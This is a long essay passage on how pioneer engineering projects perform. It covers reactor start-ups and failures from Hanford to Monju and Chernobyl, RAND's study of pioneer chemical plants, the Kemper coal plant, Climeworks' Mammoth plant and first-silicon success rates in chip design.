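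There was room for more fuel because DuPont had built more tubes than the physicists thought necessary. *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start Up*, a letter in Physics Today, gives the calculated minimum as about 1,500, so the reactor had about a third more than the minimum. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says some scientists had complained that DuPont was being too cautious. The letter credits Hood Worthington, who led DuPont's design team, with saving the project, while Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure* credits another DuPont engineer, George Graves. Workers removed the first irradiated fuel on Christmas Day, and B Reactor went on to supply plutonium for the first nuclear explosion.

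According to the Los Alamos article, Wheeler had warned that xenon and similar elements might poison the reaction. But nobody had measured how strongly xenon-135 absorbs neutrons, or could calculate it from theory. A longer test could have revealed the problem, since physicists near Chicago soon found the same effect in a small reactor once they ran it at full power for long enough. Without such a test, the spare tubes were the best protection, because they would have made up for a neutron shortage from any cause, including impure graphite or a wrong measurement.

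### Fermi 1

After the war, several countries tried to build breeder reactors, which turn ordinary uranium into more plutonium than they consume. Most breeders need fast neutrons, and water slows neutrons down, so engineers chose liquid sodium as the coolant. Sodium carries heat well and does not need high pressure, but it burns in air and reacts violently with water.

Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan, first went critical in 1963. Sodium entered at the bottom and flowed up through the fuel. A cone under the core was meant to spread out any fuel that melted and fell, so that it could not gather into a critical mass. Late in construction, engineers covered the cone with zirconium plates as a further precaution.

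On 5 October 1966, operators were slowly raising the reactor's power when they noticed unusual neutron readings and high temperatures. Radiation alarms then went off, and the operators shut the reactor down. One of the plates had come loose, and the sodium coolant had carried it up against the fuel inlets. The plate blocked most of the coolant to two fuel assemblies, which partly melted. No dangerous amount of radioactivity escaped from the plant.

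Investigators took more than a year to find and identify the loose metal, partly because the plates did not appear on the final drawings. The reactor restarted in 1970 and closed in 1972. The physics of the core had behaved as expected, and the accident came from a small part that engineers had added for safety. Long enough tests in flowing sodium might have shown that the plates could work loose, but nobody had treated them as an important part of the design. The operators were raising the power gradually, so the reactor was still far below full power when the fuel overheated, which limited the damage.

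### Monju

Japan's Monju reactor went critical in 1994 and began to supply electricity the following year. Like other breeders, it had two sodium circuits, so that a leak near the water and steam would not release the radioactive sodium from the core. On 8 December 1995, during tests at less than half power, a temperature probe broke in the second circuit, and hundreds of kilograms of sodium escaped and caught fire. *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs* (Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues, 2010) reports that the fire melted steel structures in the room but injured nobody and released no radioactivity.

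The probe sat inside a thin metal tube that stuck out into the flowing sodium. Vortices formed behind the tube and shook it until it cracked from fatigue where its diameter changed abruptly. The tube was resonating with the vortices, which many textbooks wrongly give as the cause of the Tacoma Narrows collapse. The designers had considered vibration across the flow, but the tube vibrated along it. A better calculation or a test in liquid flowing at the right speed could have exposed the weakness.

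Engineers quickly found the original fault, a broken tube, which need not have closed Monju for 14 years. But the reactor's operator, a government corporation, covered up the extent of the accident, which caused a public outcry and made it much harder to return to testing. Relicensing and court cases added years to the delay. Monju restarted in May 2010, but three months later a fuel-handling machine weighing about 3 tonnes fell into the reactor vessel. In 2016 the government decided to scrap the reactor.

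### The record of large sodium-cooled reactors

A power plant's load factor is the electricity it generates as a percentage of what it would have generated by always running at full power. The table gives lifetime load factors up to about 2009 for the large sodium-cooled reactors that supplied electricity. At that time, ordinary water-cooled reactors averaged about 80 percent.

| Reactor | Electrical power | First critical | Closed | Lifetime load factor |
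|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi 1, US | 66 MW | 1963 | 1972 | No comparable figure |
| BN-350, Kazakhstan | 350 MW | 1972 | 1999 | No comparable figure |
| Phénix, France | 250 MW | 1973 | 2009 | 34% or 45% |
| PFR, UK | 250 MW | 1974 | 1994 | 21% |
| BN-600, Russia | 600 MW | 1980 | Still running | 72% |
| Superphénix, France | 1,240 MW | 1985 | 1998 | 7% |
| Monju, Japan | 280 MW | 1994 | 2016 | Close to zero |

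Cochran and colleagues give both figures for Phénix in different chapters, probably because the chapters use different periods or power ratings. Germany completed another such reactor, SNR-300, but never operated it, according to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency.

All seven reactors in the table went critical and produced electricity, so none was a total failure. But only BN-600 came close to the average for water-cooled reactors. The problems were usually in the pipes, pumps and steam generators, not in the chain reaction. At BN-350, physicists calculated that it would need 198 fuel assemblies to go critical, and it needed 200. Its steam generators, which engineers had designed without enough experiments, caused a large sodium fire within about a year. Repairs in any sodium-cooled reactor are slow, because workers may have to remove the fuel, drain the sodium and clean out every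 trace of it before they let in air.

The American admiral Hyman Rickover had warned of this in 1956. After trying a sodium-cooled reactor in a submarine, he said such reactors were costly and complex, and that even minor faults could shut them down for long periods. Later designers therefore knew of the general danger, but not which weld or tube would fail.

The sodium-cooled reactors also had unexpected problems in the core. Neutrons make steel swell, and Soviet engineers discovered this just in time to change BN-350's fuel design. Phénix ran very well until the end of the 1980s, when its reactivity (its surplus or shortage of neutrons compared with a steady reaction) changed suddenly several times for no known reason. It was then shut down for most of 1991 to 1994 while researchers looked for the cause.

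Superphénix, the largest, was shut down for more than half the time it was connected to the grid, according to *Fast Breeder Reactors in France* (Schneider, 2009). In 1987, sodium leaked from a tank used for moving fuel. Engineers could not repair the tank, so they spent ten months developing another way to move fuel, and approval took another 13 months. In 1990, a faulty compressor let air into the sodium, which took eight months to purify. That December, the roof of the turbine hall collapsed under snow. A French court then cancelled the operating licence, and the reactor did not get a new one until 1994. It generated almost half of its lifetime output in 1996, its last year of operation, before another court ruling and a change of government ended the project.

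Superphénix's low load factor therefore reflects politics as well as engineering. The reactor produced 8.2 terawatt-hours in 11 years, a load factor of 7 percent. Excluding the roughly three years it spent waiting for a new licence raises this to only about 9 percent, so the technical problems and the approval of repairs still account for most of the lost output. In its last year, its load factor was about 35 percent, which suggests that it was improving when it closed.

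BN-600 owes part of its success to BN-350. After the fire there, Soviet engineers put BN-600's steam generators in separate compartments and added a spare, so that workers could repair one while the others kept running. The reactor had 27 sodium leaks by 1997, and 14 of them caused fires. Cochran and colleagues argue that its load factor is respectable only because its operators were willing to keep running it despite the fires. Gennadi Pshakin, who wrote the chapter on the Soviet programme, is more positive about the technology and points out that crews put out the fires without casualties. Both may be right, since the design made fires less disruptive and a Western regulator might not have allowed so many. BN-600 ran well early on, with a load factor of 72 percent in 1983, according to the IAEA Bulletin.

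The size of the step from one reactor to the next does not explain these results. BN-350's designers planned for 1,000 megawatts of heat, 200 times the initial power of BR-5, the Soviet test reactor then in use. One of the programme's historians calls this leap risky, but BN-350 ran for 27 years. Superphénix was only about five times as powerful as Phénix, but it had the worst record of the reactors with a published figure. Smaller reactors had a mixed record too. Britain's Dounreay Fast Reactor took almost four years after first going critical to reach its design power, while the American EBR-II worked for about 30 years.

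### The RBMK and its control rods

The RBMK was a Soviet reactor design with a graphite core, cooled by water in separate tubes. Its control rods had a fault that could make the reaction speed up when operators tried to stop it. Engineers detected the fault in tests more than two years before the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986, according to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which includes a report by a Soviet commission.

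Each rod had a neutron-absorbing section at the top and a graphite section below it. When an operator pulled the rod all the way out of the 7-metre core, the graphite hung in the middle with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. The graphite was there to keep water, which absorbs more neutrons, out of the space the absorber had left. When the rod moved down again, the absorber entered at the top while the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom, so the reaction sped up in the lower part of the core before the absorber could reach it. Full insertion took 18 seconds. Engineers call this the positive scram effect, after the emergency shutdown, or scram, in which all the rods moved down together.

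The effect of a scram depended on how many control rods were already partly inserted. Operators measured this with the operating reactivity margin, which expressed the absorption available from inserted rods as a number of standard rods. Calculations after the accident showed that with a margin of 30 rods, a scram would strongly slow the reaction. With 15, the lowest value normally allowed, it would have only a weak effect in the first six seconds. With seven, it would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

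Such a delay was dangerous because boiling could also speed up the reaction. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so in some conditions extra boiling led to more power and still more boiling. This effect grew as the fuel aged. A fresh core that lost all its water would have become less reactive, but a core that had run for a long time would have become more reactive, so a start-up test with fresh fuel could not have shown how the core would behave years later. The increase in the older core would have been four to five times *β*, the share of neutrons that appear late, typically seconds after a nucleus splits. Once the surplus exceeds *β*, the reaction no longer depends on those late neutrons, and the power can multiply within a second.

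Start-up tests revealed the control-rod fault in late 1983, when engineers observed its effect at Ignalina 1 in Lithuania and at Chernobyl 4, the reactor that later exploded. In a translated letter on the website Forgotten Chernobyl, an official writes that reactivity at Ignalina initially rose by only 0.03*β* when the 24 emergency rods moved in. If the letter is genuine, this may help explain why people underrated the danger. But the programme's scientific manager warned that an emergency shutdown could add reactivity after a large reduction in power, and asked for a careful study of other dangerous situations.

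The commissions that supervised the start-ups proposed redesigning the rods and limiting how many operators could withdraw completely. The chief designer recommended a limit of 150 fully withdrawn rods, with the others inserted at least half a metre into the core. The authorities had adopted neither measure by 1986. A 1965 draft design had included absorbers as long as the core, but the designers later shortened them. Apparently many people believed the dangerous conditions would never occur.

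During a turbine test at Chernobyl 4, the power fell too low, xenon built up, and the operators withdrew almost all the control rods to keep the reaction going. World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors* confirms that they did not know about the positive scram effect. Then they started the scram, and seconds later a power surge destroyed the reactor. The IAEA's advisers thought the rods had probably made a decisive contribution, but could not be certain what had started the surge. They also criticized the operators for changing the test procedure on the spot.

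After the Chernobyl accident, engineers fitted the other RBMKs with better rods, extra absorbers and a separate set of fast emergency rods that took 2.5 seconds to act. The first large RBMK had by then been running for more than 12 years, so a count of first units would class the design as a success. An accident there in 1975 had given an earlier warning, but the operators at Chernobyl had never learned its causes. Unlike the Hanford engineers, who had a margin against a danger they had not measured, the Soviet engineers had measured the danger but did not add a margin.

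### First units of recent power reactors

Recent first units have mostly worked, but late. The EPR, a large French-German design, and the American AP1000 are both pressurized water reactors, the most common type in the world. China's HTR-PM is more unusual. Its two small reactors drive a single turbine, and they use helium as the coolant and thousands of fuel balls, each about the size of a billiard ball.

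| Plant | Construction began | Planned start | Actual start | Planned cost | Later cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland (EPR) | 2005 | 2009 | 2023 | About €3 billion | About €11 billion |
| Flamanville 3, France (EPR) | 2007 | 2012 | 2024 | €3.3 billion | About €13 billion before financing |
| Vogtle 3, US (AP1000) | 2013 | 2016 | 2023 | About $14 billion for two units | More than $30 billion for two units |
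| HTR-PM, China | 2012 | About 2017 | 2023 | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |

The start date is when regular operation began, except at Flamanville, where it is when the reactor first supplied electricity to the grid. The costs are only roughly comparable because some include interest and inflation and others do not. Even so, the two EPRs cost several times as much as planned, and they took about 17 years instead of four or five. Vogtle 3 took ten years instead of three, and HTR-PM took about twice as long as planned.

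All four plants have produced electricity, and none has had a serious accident, so none failed in the sense of building a reactor that does not work. But all four missed their planned dates by more than a year, which is a failure by another definition. An investor might care most about the delays, but they are weak evidence of whether engineers can predict how a new reactor will behave.

A delay can result from catching a fault in time. At Flamanville, tests showed too much carbon in parts of the steel reactor vessel, and inspectors found defective welds in the main steam pipes. The regulator required further tests and repairs before the reactor could start. Many other delays had little to do with nuclear physics. Builders began work before the designs were complete, and both France and the United States had lost experienced suppliers and workers after years of building few reactors.

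Not all of these plants were the first of their design to run. Olkiluoto 3 was the first EPR under construction, but China's Taishan 1 began operating more than four years before it, in 2018. Operators later shut Taishan 1 for about a year because of damaged fuel rods, so the first EPR to run had a technical problem that years of design and testing had missed. China also started the first AP1000 in 2018, so Vogtle 3's design was new to its builders and regulator but already running elsewhere. HTR-PM also had predecessors, including a small Chinese test reactor and two German reactors.

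The table also leaves out abandoned projects. The owners of two AP1000s at V.C. Summer in South Carolina stopped building them in 2017, after spending about $9 billion.

### New designs that went critical in 2026

In 2025, President Trump ordered the US Department of Energy to approve at least three new reactors that would go critical by 4 July 2026. Four reactors met that deadline, according to POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026).

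| Reactor | Company | Site | First critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 June 2026 |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | San Rafael Energy Lab, Utah | 18 June 2026 |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | Idaho National Laboratory | 30 June 2026 |
| Aalo-X test reactor | Aalo Atomics | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 July 2026 |

Aalo's reactor went critical 20 minutes after midnight on the day of the deadline, eight months after the company broke ground. That is far faster than Olkiluoto or Vogtle, but the projects are hardly comparable, because Aalo's is a small test reactor that the government authorized through a shorter process than commercial plants have to complete.

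All four ran at "zero power", just enough for a chain reaction. New Atlas' *Modular next-gen US nuclear reactor goes critical* (2026) explains that such a test checks the calculations of the core's physics, the arrangement of the fuel and the control rods. It produces almost no heat and needs no flowing coolant. The companies have therefore shown that they could obtain fuel, build a core, satisfy the department and control a chain reaction.

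A zero-power test cannot reveal many of the problems that troubled earlier reactors. Xenon and the swelling of steel would be negligible at such low power. Fermi 1 first went critical three years before the loose plate blocked its coolant, and Monju 20 months before its probe broke. Physicists could already predict BN-350's critical size to within about 1 percent in the 1970s, and Aalo's president, Yasir Arafat, has said that "the hardest problem in nuclear was never the physics". We can therefore infer little from four successes at this stage about how often the finished power plants will fail.

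The results also do not give a success rate for the whole programme. Breakthrough Journal's *Building Nuclear Reactors the Way Ford Builds Trucks* (2026) counts 11 companies in the pilot programme. Three of them met the deadline, while Deployable Energy took part through a separate initiative. The other eight were late, but their reactors might still work.

The next tests will be harder. Antares plans to generate electricity in 2027 and to supply the military in 2028, according to Fox News' *Antares reaches reactor criticality under Trump pilot program, marking major nuclear milestone* (2026). Aalo still has to test its sodium systems, run at full power and produce electricity. It hopes to have a commercial design ready within 18 months of its July start-up. That is less time than passed between Monju first going critical and its sodium fire.

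## Pioneer chemical and energy plants

In a 1981 study for RAND, Merrow and colleagues measured how new each chemical plant was and compared that with how much it produced. Most counts of rockets, bridges and reactors only separate new designs from familiar ones.

The US Department of Energy funded the work because the government was about to subsidize plants that make liquid fuel from coal and shale. Companies had built too few of these for a statistical study, so the researchers collected data from 34 chemical, oil, mining and engineering companies on 44 broadly similar plants. The plants were in the United States or Canada and cost an average of $175 million in 1980 dollars. The researchers favoured large, innovative plants but included some standard ones for comparison.

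### Output after the first six months

They measured performance as a plant's average output in months 7 to 12 after start-up, as a percentage of its design capacity. They excluded the first six months, which gave operators time for ordinary repairs. Companies usually assumed a plant would produce 85 to 95 percent of its design capacity, with the rest lost to maintenance. The 43 plants with enough data performed as follows.

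| Output in months 7–12 (percent of design capacity) | Plants |
|---|---|
| 0–25 | 3 |
| 26–50 | 7 |
| 51–75 | 9 |
| More than 75 | 24 |

The 43 plants produced an average of 72 percent of their design capacity. Twenty-two (51 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 37 to 65 percent) missed the usual minimum target of 85 percent. Ten produced half their design capacity or less. The owners of many of these later permanently lowered the plant's official capacity, and most said they had lost money.

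The standard plants raised the average. The nine plants with no new process steps averaged 94 percent, while the other 34 averaged 66 percent.

Output rose quickly from about 40 percent in the first three months but had almost stopped rising by the end of the year. Merrow and colleagues thought that a plant still working badly after 12 months would rarely improve much unless its owner paid for major changes. In *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities*, Hess (1985) concluded that companies typically need four or five years to fix the basic performance problems of an innovative plant.

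A slow start is expensive even if the plant eventually works. Merrow and colleagues calculated the oil price a hypothetical $1.6 billion shale oil plant would need to earn a 15 percent return. If the plant ran at 85 percent of capacity for its 20-year life, it would need just under $40 a barrel. At 50 percent, it would need more than $60. If it ran at 30 percent for three years and 90 percent after that, it would still need more than $50.

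### Early cost estimates

The researchers also compared the final costs of 40 of the plants with 106 cost estimates for those plants. They first removed the effects of inflation and other outside causes, and of changes in what the owner wanted to build.

| When the company made the estimate | Estimates | Average, as a share of final cost | Range that estimators expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| During research and development | 7 | 49% | 60–140% |
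| Before the project was fully defined | 18 | 62% | 70–130% |
| At the end of project definition | 30 | 78% | 80–120% |
| With at least 30 percent of the engineering complete | 27 | 83% | 90–110% |
| With the engineering nearly complete | 24 | 93% | 95–105% |

At every stage, the average estimate was below the range estimators expected. All outside causes together, including the inflation and regulation that companies often blamed, accounted for only about a quarter of the shortfall.

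Merrow and colleagues fitted an equation to these estimates. The estimated cost divided by the final cost is approximately

1.122 − 0.00297*P* − 0.0213*I* − 0.0114*C* + 0.00111*D* − *kF*

Here *P* is the percentage of the estimated cost spent on technology new to commercial use, *I* is a 0-to-5 rating of trouble with impurities during development, and *C* is the number of linked steps in the plant. *D* is the percentage of three easily forgotten items, such as the cost of land, included in the estimate. *F* rates how well the project is defined, from 2 for a fully defined project to 8 for one with no site and no engineering. Its coefficient, *k*, is 0.0636 while the process is still in research and development, and 0.0401 after that.

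Suppose a company is planning an eight-step plant whose process is still in development. New technology accounts for half the cost, impurities are a serious problem (*I* = 4), the estimate includes one of the three items (*D* = 33), and the project is poorly defined (*F* = 7). The equation gives 0.39, so an estimate of $100 million implies a final cost of about $257 million. For an equally poorly defined project with a proven process, no new technology and no impurity problems, the equation gives 0.79, and the same estimate implies a final cost of about $127 million. Much of the error therefore comes from estimating too early, which can happen with any plant.

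### The performance equation

The equation for a plant's output in months 7 to 12, as a percentage of design capacity, has only four variables:

output = 85.77 − 9.69*N* + 0.33*B* − 4.12*W* − 17.91*S*

*N* is the number of process steps that are new to commercial use, including any that had worked only in a pilot plant. A step is a group of equipment that makes one chemical or physical change to the material. Each new step lowers the expected output by nearly ten percentage points, almost regardless of the step's cost. Merrow and colleagues attributed this to the links between steps, because if one important step fails, the rest may have to stop.

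*B* is the percentage of the heat and material balances that the engineers knew from earlier plants. These equations describe how much energy and material enters and leaves each step, and engineers use them to size the equipment. If the numbers aren't available from earlier plants, the engineers have to calculate them from theory. The researchers were surprised to find that *B* had a strong effect, almost independent of the number of new steps. They suspected that *B* reflected where in the process the new steps were. If only the last of ten steps is new, engineers know nearly all the balances from earlier plants, but if the first is new, they have to guess what will flow into the other nine.

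*W* is company engineers' rating, from 0 to 5, of how much trouble the team had with waste handling during development. *S* is 1 if the plant's main raw material or product is a solid, and 0 if it is a liquid or gas.

The table gives worked examples for two invented plants. The first makes a liquid by familiar steps, and the second processes a solid and has four new steps. The first plant's value for *B* is close to the sample average for liquid and gas plants, and the second's is close to the average for solids plants.

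| Term | Conventional plant | Effect | Pioneer plant | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 85.8 | | 85.8 |
| New steps (*N*) | 0 | 0 | 4 | −38.8 |
| Balances known (*B*) | 70 | +23.1 | 25 | +8.3 |
| Waste trouble (*W*) | 2 | −8.2 | 3 | −12.4 |
| Solids (*S*) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −17.9 |
| Expected output | | 101% | | 25% |

Output can slightly exceed 100 percent because companies sometimes install larger equipment than they need. But the equation predicts 119 percent for a conventional plant with perfect balances and no waste problems, so its predictions at the extremes should not be taken literally.

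The four variables account for about 90 percent of the variation in output among the 43 plants, with a typical error of about 9 percentage points. The fit would probably be worse for other plants, because Merrow and colleagues chose the variables from a long list of candidates and fitted the coefficients to the same 43 plants. They had no second group to test the result on. Companies supplied the waste rating after the plants had started up, and engineers may remember more trouble at a plant that turned out badly. The number of new steps is less subject to hindsight.

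The researchers found no link between a plant's performance and its capacity or total cost, and plants completed later did no better than earlier ones. Complex plants did slightly worse, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the four variables.

RAND intended other people to use the equations, and Horvath's *Pioneer Plants Study User’s Manual* (1983) explains where to find the inputs and how to interpret them. In *An Application of the Pioneer Plants Study Methodology* (1987), Hess, Merrow and Pei tried the method on a proposed power station of a new type. They found the results reasonable, but wanted data from four to six real power plant projects before anyone relied on the equations for advanced power plants.

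### Why solids cause trouble

Engineers can usually calculate how a liquid will flow through a pipe, but the flow of a powder is harder to predict. A powder may form an arch over an outlet and stop, then suddenly pour out, and its behaviour can change with the dampness and size of the grains.

In the 1981 sample, the 15 plants that handled solids averaged 49 percent of design capacity, and only two reached 85 percent. The other 28 plants averaged 84 percent, and 19 reached 85 percent. According to the equation, about half of this 35-point gap is due to the solids. Most of the rest arises because engineers knew only 26 percent of the balances for the solids plants from earlier experience, compared with 69 percent for the others.

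Merrow (1986), in *A Quantitative Assessment of R&D Requirements for Solids Processing Technology*, found that the main problems in solids plants were usually physical and mechanical rather than chemical. They included moving the material, abrasion, corrosion and especially waste handling. New solids plants performed no better than old ones, which suggests the industry was not learning much from its failures.

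Specialists say this has not changed enough. Bell (2005), in *Challenges in the scale-up of particulate processes*, wrote from his experience at DuPont that operators often underestimate how hard solids are to handle. A conference abstract, AIChE's *Question & Answer* (2018), attributes the problem to a lack of basic understanding, which forces companies to rely on experiments whose results depend on the size and layout of the equipment, so a small test can mislead. These are specialists' opinions rather than new measurements. Bell, Hendrickson and colleagues (2019), in *Economic justification for particle technology*, proposed repeating Merrow's work, which they acknowledged was 35 years old and limited in scope. They hoped the new figures would help justify more research in their field.

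More recently, most of the first plants to make biofuel from straw, wood and other tough plant material never reached their design capacity, and many have closed. Much of the trouble came from handling the raw material and feeding it into the process.

### The Kemper County coal plant

Mississippi Power, a subsidiary of the utility Southern Company, owned the Kemper County project in Mississippi, a power plant with a chemical plant attached. The plant was meant to turn lignite (a soft, wet coal) from a nearby mine into fuel gas, capture about 65 percent of the carbon dioxide, and burn the gas in turbines to generate up to 582 megawatts.

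The turbines and the solvent process for capturing carbon dioxide were based on established technology, but the gasifier, where the coal reacts to form the fuel gas, had never run at commercial scale. Southern Company had developed it with the engineering firm KBR and the Department of Energy at a test site in Wilsonville, Alabama. They ran a small version there for years, tried Mississippi lignite in it, and tested equipment for feeding in coal and removing ash. But the test gasifier used only about 50 tons of coal a day, and each of Kemper's two gasifiers had to handle more than 100 times as much. Southern Company had planned to build the first commercial gasifier of this type in Orlando, Florida, but that project was cancelled in 2007.

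Merrow and colleagues had warned against such a jump. They advised that a demonstration plant should be large enough to use equipment of the same size as the commercial plant's, because in their data a technology counted as proven only if it had been used commercially.

Construction at Kemper began in 2010. The company planned to open the whole plant in 2014, and the turbines started that year, but on natural gas. The gasifiers first produced fuel gas in 2016, after workers had repaired their heat-resistant linings. The ash removal systems then caused repeated trouble. By early 2017 both gasifiers had supplied the turbines, but the operators could not keep the whole system running reliably. Tubes in the equipment that cooled the hot gas also leaked, and the company expected to need about two years to replace the faulty parts.

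In June 2017, state regulators pressed Mississippi Power to run the plant on natural gas alone, and the company suspended work on the gasifiers. By then the cost had risen from less than $3 billion to about $7.5 billion. Crews demolished the gasification structure in 2021, and the turbines still burn natural gas.

Kemper's failures fit Merrow's description of solids plants. The gasifiers could turn lignite into usable gas, and much of the trouble was in linings, ash and leaking tubes. The RAND equation would also have predicted a poor start. It gives an expected output of 43 percent if we guess that there were three new steps (feeding the lignite, gasifying it and removing the ash), that engineers knew half of the balances and that waste trouble rated 3. We made these guesses with hindsight, though most of the inputs would have been available in 2010, and the equation was not designed for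 power plants.

Technical faults and cheap natural gas together ended the project. Gas had become much cheaper than the planners had expected, so even a working gasifier might not have been worth running. If gas had been expensive, the company would have had a stronger reason to replace the tubes and try again.

### A carbon capture plant in Iceland

In May 2024, the Swiss company Climeworks opened Mammoth, a plant that removes carbon dioxide from the air. Fans draw air through filters that hold the carbon dioxide, and heat then releases it for storage underground. Mammoth's design capacity is 36,000 tonnes a year, nine times that of Orca, the company's previous plant in Iceland.

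In 2025 the Icelandic newspaper Heimildin reported that Mammoth had captured about 105 tonnes of CO2 in its first ten months, about 0.35 percent of the 30,000 tonnes it would have captured at full capacity. That percentage makes the technology look worse than it was, because Climeworks opened the plant with only 12 of its 72 collector units in place. But even those 12 captured only about 2 percent of the roughly 5,000 tonnes they should have captured in that time.

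Ten months is early compared with Hess's four or five years, so the plant may still improve. Climeworks also had little time to learn from Orca, which opened in September 2021 and fell short of its design capacity, before it began building Mammoth in June 2022. Merrow and colleagues had cautioned that a company loses much of the benefit of a pioneer plant if it designs and builds the next one before the first is running well.

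### Novelty or management

It is hard to tell how much of this was bad engineering and how much was bad management. At Kemper, the company started building before it had finished the design, and it stood to lose federal tax credits if the plant opened late. Either the early start or the deadline could have hurt a plant with no new technology. In the cost overruns of recent reactors, too, it is hard to separate the effects of a new design from those of starting too soon.

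Business decisions determine whether a plant operates well more often than technical problems do, according to *Closing the Operational Performance Gap* by Independent Project Analysis (IPA), a consulting firm that Merrow founded in 1987. IPA examined projects that had produced less than 80 percent of their design capacity in the first year because of poor business planning. In about half of them, companies had misjudged the market, for example by overestimating demand. Other common causes, each affecting 20 to 30 percent of the projects, included lost customers, deliberately oversized plants and trouble with raw materials. The losses often lasted more than 18 months.

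This is weak evidence that management matters more than novelty. IPA does not say how many projects it examined. It also chose them because their problems came from outside the plant, so the breakdown cannot show how common technical failures are by comparison. The firm sells advice on planning projects, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that better planning would prevent most failures.

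IPA and RAND also counted different things. RAND left out losses from weak demand and scarce raw materials, which are among the main causes on IPA's list. Investors care about these losses as well as technical ones, but only the technical losses show how well engineers can predict a new plant's performance.

The RAND data provide little evidence on whether management affected results. The researchers asked about the project manager's authority, staff turnover and the experience of key people, but found no relationship strong enough to use. These are crude measures, so good management may still matter a great deal. The cost analysis also left out some of the clearest cases of bad management, in which managers rejected an estimate as too high and ordered a lower one. The new estimate was usually even further below the final cost. The researchers dropped these estimates because they reflected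 managers' orders rather than new knowledge of the plant.

How much new technology to use is partly a management decision. Merrow and colleagues found that companies often introduced several new steps in one plant when they could have introduced each separately. According to the equation, cutting the number of new steps from four to one would raise expected output by 29 percentage points. *Understanding the Outcomes of Mega-Projects* (Merrow, McDonnell and Arguden, 1988), a study of 52 very large civilian projects, advised sponsors to ask whether new technology was essential and to plan more carefully for legal and political problems.

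Poor management alone does not easily explain why output fell so steadily with each new step, or why plants that processed solids did so much worse than others. It could if badly managed companies also tended to choose more new steps and to work with solids. Nobody can rule that out from 43 plants, but the simpler explanation is that engineers could not predict how the new equipment would behave. Better managers could have tested more, allowed more time or built something less ambitious, but they would still have had to run the new steps at full size to find out whether they worked.

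## Computer chips on first manufacture

Most digital chips in the industry's main survey need more than one try, even though chip designers can predict how a new design will behave much better than the builders of pioneer chemical plants could. A digital chip is a network of switches that follow simple logical rules, and a computer can work out what the network will do with any given input before the chip is made. If first attempts failed mainly because designers didn't know enough physics, digital chips should nearly always work the first time.

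Companies also have good reason to get a chip right the first time. A factory prints a chip's circuits through a set of patterned plates called masks, and Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* puts the cost of one set at tens of millions of dollars for a 3-nanometre chip. Making corrected chips takes months, and if the chip is meant for a new phone or car, the delay can make the company miss a whole product cycle.

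### From design to first silicon

Chip design starts with a specification of what the chip must do. Engineers write out the circuit in a language that resembles a programming language, and software turns this into a layout of wires and logic gates (small circuits that each perform one logical operation). The team simulates the design on a computer with chosen inputs and compares the results with the specification.

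Simulation is accurate but slow. According to a Siemens press release, simulation and emulation (running the design on special hardware) can cover at most a few billion clock cycles in a practical amount of time. A one-gigahertz chip runs that many in seconds. Engineers can run more cycles by loading the design onto FPGAs, which are chips that a user can rewire after manufacture. Siemens and the chip company Nvidia ran tens of trillions of cycles this way within days, but a one-gigahertz chip would run ten trillion in less than three hours.

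Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a circuit has a stated property. For example, a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 10²² years, but software can prove that the circuit is right for every pair by reasoning about its logic. Proofs become harder when a circuit has memory, because each extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states, and a thousand bits allow about 10³⁰¹. The software doesn't have to check each state separately, but it still can't handle some large circuits, so engineers usually prove properties of separate blocks and rely on simulation and prototypes for the whole chip.

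A proof also covers only the property that engineers specified, under the assumptions they made about the inputs. The supplier of Ariane 5's guidance box could have proved that the box would shut down after an error, as its specification required, and the rocket would still have been lost. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes the same problem in chips. A product can fail when its hardware, software and power supply interact in real use, even if each block is correct and every proof succeeds.

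Once the team is satisfied with the design, the factory makes a first batch, known as first silicon, and engineers test it in a laboratory. They can use software to work around some faults. If that isn't enough, they correct the design and order a respin, which is another round of manufacture.

### The Wilson Research Group survey

Since 2007, the Wilson Research Group has regularly surveyed chip engineers for Siemens EDA (formerly Mentor), which sells software for designing and verifying chips. The group asks how many rounds of manufacture a project needed before production. A project has first-silicon success if it needed only one.

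About 30 percent of chip projects succeeded on first manufacture over the two decades to 2022, according to Siemens' *Part 12*, a post on that year's survey. The rate has since fallen steeply. The table also uses Siemens' *Conclusion* (2017) for 2016, Semiconductor Engineering's *ASIC/IC Verification Trends With A Focus On Factors Of Silicon Success* for 2020, Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) and Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026).

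| Survey | Participants | First-silicon success |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,738 | 33% |
| 2020 | 1,492 | 32% |
| 2022 | 980 | 24% |
| 2024 | 597 | 14% |
| 2026 | 604 | 5% |

The participants include people who work on FPGAs, but the success rates exclude FPGA designs because they need no manufacture of their own. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 320 participants who worked on other chips, so the 5 percent represents about 16 people. If the 320 were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would be 3 to 8 percent.

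They were probably not a random sample of the industry. An unusually large share worked on processors and AI chips, which are among the hardest to design, and a survey with more simple chips might have found a higher rate. Siemens EDA also changed how it recruits. Until 2022, participants came from industry lists, including the members of a Siemens training site, according to Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*. Since 2024, they have come from a company that supplies survey participants. Siemens EDA warns against treating results from before and after the change as equivalent. (Its 2024 report describes a random selection from purchased industry lists, so it is not entirely clear what changed that year.)

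The fall from 24 to 14 percent is therefore hard to interpret. But the rate also fell from 2020 to 2022 under the old method and from 2024 to 2026 under the new one. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the latest fall, but a change in the kinds of chips participants worked on might.

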